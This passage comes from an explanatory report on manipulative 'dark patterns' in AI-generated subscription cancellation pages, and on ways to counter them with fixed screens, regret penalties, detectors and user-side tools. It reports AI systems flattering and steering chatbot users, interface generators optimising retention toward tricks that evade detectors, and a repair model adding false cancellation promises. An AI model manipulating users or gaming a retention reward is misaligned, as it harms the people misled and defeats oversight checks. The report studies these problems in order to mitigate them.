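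| Shrinks and fades the exit link | No, because the link still takes one click | Equal size and contrast for staying and leaving |
| Lists everything the member will lose | No, if the list is on the same page | Fixed wording |
| Offers only "Pause Membership" | Only if a pause does not count as leaving | A check that billing has stopped |
| Falsely claims that a discount ends tonight | No | A comparison with the price data |

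The rule can also reject a good page. If joining took one click, a confirmation step that prevents accidental cancellation would break the rule. An operator could comply by making it harder to join, which would help nobody. And if the system is still rewarded for every member who stays, it will tend to favour manipulative tactics that the rules don't cover, such as guilt-inducing wording. Nobody appears to have measured how far fixed screens or step rules reduce dark patterns in generated interfaces, so the main argument for them is that they make some manipulative designs impossible.

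### Changing what the system is rewarded for

An operator can instead remove the reward for manipulation. In the earlier calculations, clean pages became more common only when the penalty for each regretted stay exceeded the reward for a stay. To apply such a penalty, the operator needs evidence of regret, and the easiest to get is reversals, such as members who come back to cancel within two months, ask for a refund or dispute the payment with their bank. Most businesses already have these records, so collecting them costs little.

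Counting reversals misses many of the people who matter most, because a member who could not find the exit link the first time may fail again and then look like a loyal customer in the data. The operator should count every return to the cancellation page, whether or not the member manages to leave, and show a plain page on the second visit.

Other people never realise that anything influenced them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them. Participants could flag manipulative replies, but 80% flagged none. They flagged only 4% of replies that flattered them or agreed too readily, yet followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of those cases. The study only covered conversation, and a faint link on a screen may be easier or harder to notice than a manipulative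 reply. But if people overlook manipulation on screens as often, complaints will badly undercount it.

A survey would reach people who do not complain, but asking "Did you mean to stay?" could make a contented member start to doubt. Some people also regret a choice they made on a fair page. To account for this, the operator can permanently keep a small random share of members on a plain interface, as in the audit trial described earlier, and compare their reversals with everyone else's.

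Suppose 1,000 members open the plain cancellation page and another 1,000 open generated pages. With the plain page, 200 stay, and 20 of them come back to cancel within two months. With the generated pages, 260 stay and 50 come back to cancel. The generated pages initially kept 60 more members, but 30 more came back to cancel, which halves the gain. If only half of the people who regret staying come back, the generated pages led 60 more people to regret staying, as many as the extra members they initially kept.

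The operator should assign visitors to groups before they join, and the comparison has to run for a long time. In the newspaper experiment by Miller and colleagues, auto-renewal's early advantage took about a year to reverse, and much of the loss came from readers who never subscribed. A comparison that starts on the cancellation page would miss these people. If the generated interface is better, people in the comparison group go without that benefit while it runs.

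None of the experiments with interface generators described earlier subtracted a penalty for regret. The closest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who studied shopping chatbots and collected ratings after the simulated customer had seen the outcome.

### Checking and repairing each screen

A detector can inspect each finished screen before the user sees it. Pandey reports that a rule-based detector took an average of 2.4 seconds per page. Shi and colleagues' DPAgent system took 1.6 seconds to explore the site, 0.9 seconds to detect dark patterns and 1.1 seconds to repair them. Users would hardly notice such a delay after waiting a minute for a model to write a whole page, but it would annoy them on a screen that otherwise appears at once. An operator could check only the riskier screens, such as sign-up and cancellation forms, and skip order-tracking screens.

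Detectors make mistakes in both directions, but false alarms matter less here than in an audit. If the system replaces every flagged page with a plain fixed one, a false alarm only means that somebody sees a plainer page. Missed dark patterns are more serious, particularly when the system chooses among several drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts are manipulative and the detector catches 88% of those. Only 0.6% of drafts are then both manipulative and undetected. But among 50 independent drafts, the chance of at least one is:

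1 − 0.994^50 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

If the system picks the draft that keeps the most members, it will tend to pick a manipulative draft that got past the detector. The risk is much lower than the 92% chance without a check, but the selection now favours tricks that the detector misses. An operator can reduce the problem by choosing the draft on a measure other than retention and by auditing the results with a different detector.

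A faster, specialised checker might be possible. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to score how well a screen matches a set of reference designs, and it beat GPT-5.6 Luna by up to 11% at this task. An operator could try giving such a model plain, fair pages as references. However, their model judges whether a screen is consistent with a design style, so it could miss a dark pattern that matches the company's style.

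A model can also rewrite a page instead of rejecting it. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the code of 22 manipulative pages and four fair ones and told it to "Make that less manipulative". They fed each result back to the model for ten rounds and repeated the process five times. Results were best after three rounds, when the model had fully removed the manipulation in 45% of cases and partly removed it in another 24%, but had broken the page in 16% of cases.

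It also introduced new problems. After removing a shaming phrase from a refusal button, it often greyed out one of the buttons. It invented a subscription that customers could cancel at any time and changed a product's size from XXL to XL. In a trick question, it reversed the meaning of the text, so people who followed the new wording would have done the opposite of what they wanted.

The researchers then used these mistakes to write twelve rules, which they added to the first request. After three rounds, the model fully removed the manipulation in 72% of cases and partly in 19%, and it broke or falsified the page in only 3%. It left nearly all the fair pages as good as before. But the test used the same 26 pages whose faults had inspired the rules, so results on new pages would probably be worse. The model still occasionally added a false promise that people could cancel at any time, which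 on a subscription page could be worse than the original trick.

Schäfer and colleagues tested only interface interference and social engineering, because they expected obstruction, forced action and sneaking to need other remedies. On a cancellation page, a similar repair might make the buttons equally prominent and remove guilt-inducing wording, but it could not shorten a process whose later steps the operator's server controls.

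### Software on the user's side

Users can act against manipulative design without waiting for the operator. In *From Awareness to Action*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built Dark Pita, a browser extension that points out dark patterns on popular services, explains their effects and offers redesigned versions. They held workshops with 12 people, then had 15 others use the extension for two weeks. These users felt more in control, and which patterns they wanted to change depended on the site and what they were doing there. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions. The researchers also prepared each redesign by hand, which is impossible for a page generated at runtime.

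Shi and colleagues automated this work with DPAgent, which sits between the user's browser and the web. It can add a warning, highlight an important link, block a disguised advertisement, restore the user's cookie preference or make competing buttons look alike. They limited it to these five actions because free rewriting could break a page. On their test pages, which concerned privacy, DPAgent repaired 218 of the 282 dark patterns (77.3%).

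DPAgent flagged the homepages of 167 out of 485 popular websites and could not repair 47 of them, a failure rate of 28%. The paper's figure of 9.7% also counts the homepages that had nothing to repair. Forty people looked at eight examples and rated the tool's effectiveness 4.10 out of 5 on average, but they did not use it to make decisions.

DPAgent saves repaired pages and explores frequently visited sites while the device is idle, so users rarely have to wait. If every page is newly generated, there is no saved copy, and the user has to wait each time. DPAgent also sends screenshots to an outside model, which people may not want for pages about their health or bank account.

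Warnings are simpler, and experimental evidence suggests they can change behaviour. In the chatbot experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave some participants a warning whenever a detector found manipulation. These participants followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% without warnings. Neither briefing people beforehand nor requiring a written response to each warning had a significant effect, although the 63.0% rate in the written-response group was not clearly different from the rate with simple warnings. People who received simple warnings did not flag more manipulation, so a warning may help people who still cannot identify the trick.

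A user might instead send an AI agent to cancel. Cuvin and colleagues found that having a second model check for dark patterns reduced the patterns' success against agents by 28.6% on average. The reduction was smaller for patterns that took several steps to get around, which is a drawback if the agent has to get through a long cancellation process.

### Who has reason to adopt these measures?

| Measure | Who has reason to adopt it | What discourages it |
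|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions | Model developers, who can add them once for all customers | Some customers may prefer a model that sells more |
| Fixed screens | Merchants, who can lose a payment over an unclear order button | Failed cancellations bring in revenue |
| Component catalogues | App makers, who gain security and a consistent style | They limit what an app can show |
| Counting regret | Businesses that depend on long subscriptions | Managers may be judged on this quarter's figures |
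| Checks before display | Operators and assistant providers that could be fined | Each check costs time and money |
| User-side tools | Users, consumer groups and browser makers | Somebody has to pay for and maintain them |

Operators control most of these measures, and they also profit when people fail to leave. Honest design can be profitable too. The newspaper eventually lost subscribers because of auto-renewal, and Google found it worthwhile to show fewer advertisements. But Einav and colleagues' payment-card study suggests that obstacles to cancelling can still raise revenue.

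Honesty probably benefits a business mainly when customers can recognise it before they buy, and few people inspect a cancellation page before subscribing. A business that wants credit for easy cancellation therefore has to show people the process before they subscribe and convince them that they will get the same one.

A fixed cancellation page makes such a promise easier to believe. The business can publish the page, and customers or journalists can check that everyone gets it. Nobody outside the company can easily check a promise about pages that a model will later generate for each person. An honest operator therefore has a commercial reason not to let the model generate the cancellation page, although none of these studies tested whether advertising a fixed one attracts customers. That reason is weakest for a business whose customers seldom notice a small monthly charge, and the law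 would probably have to push such a business to use a fixed page.
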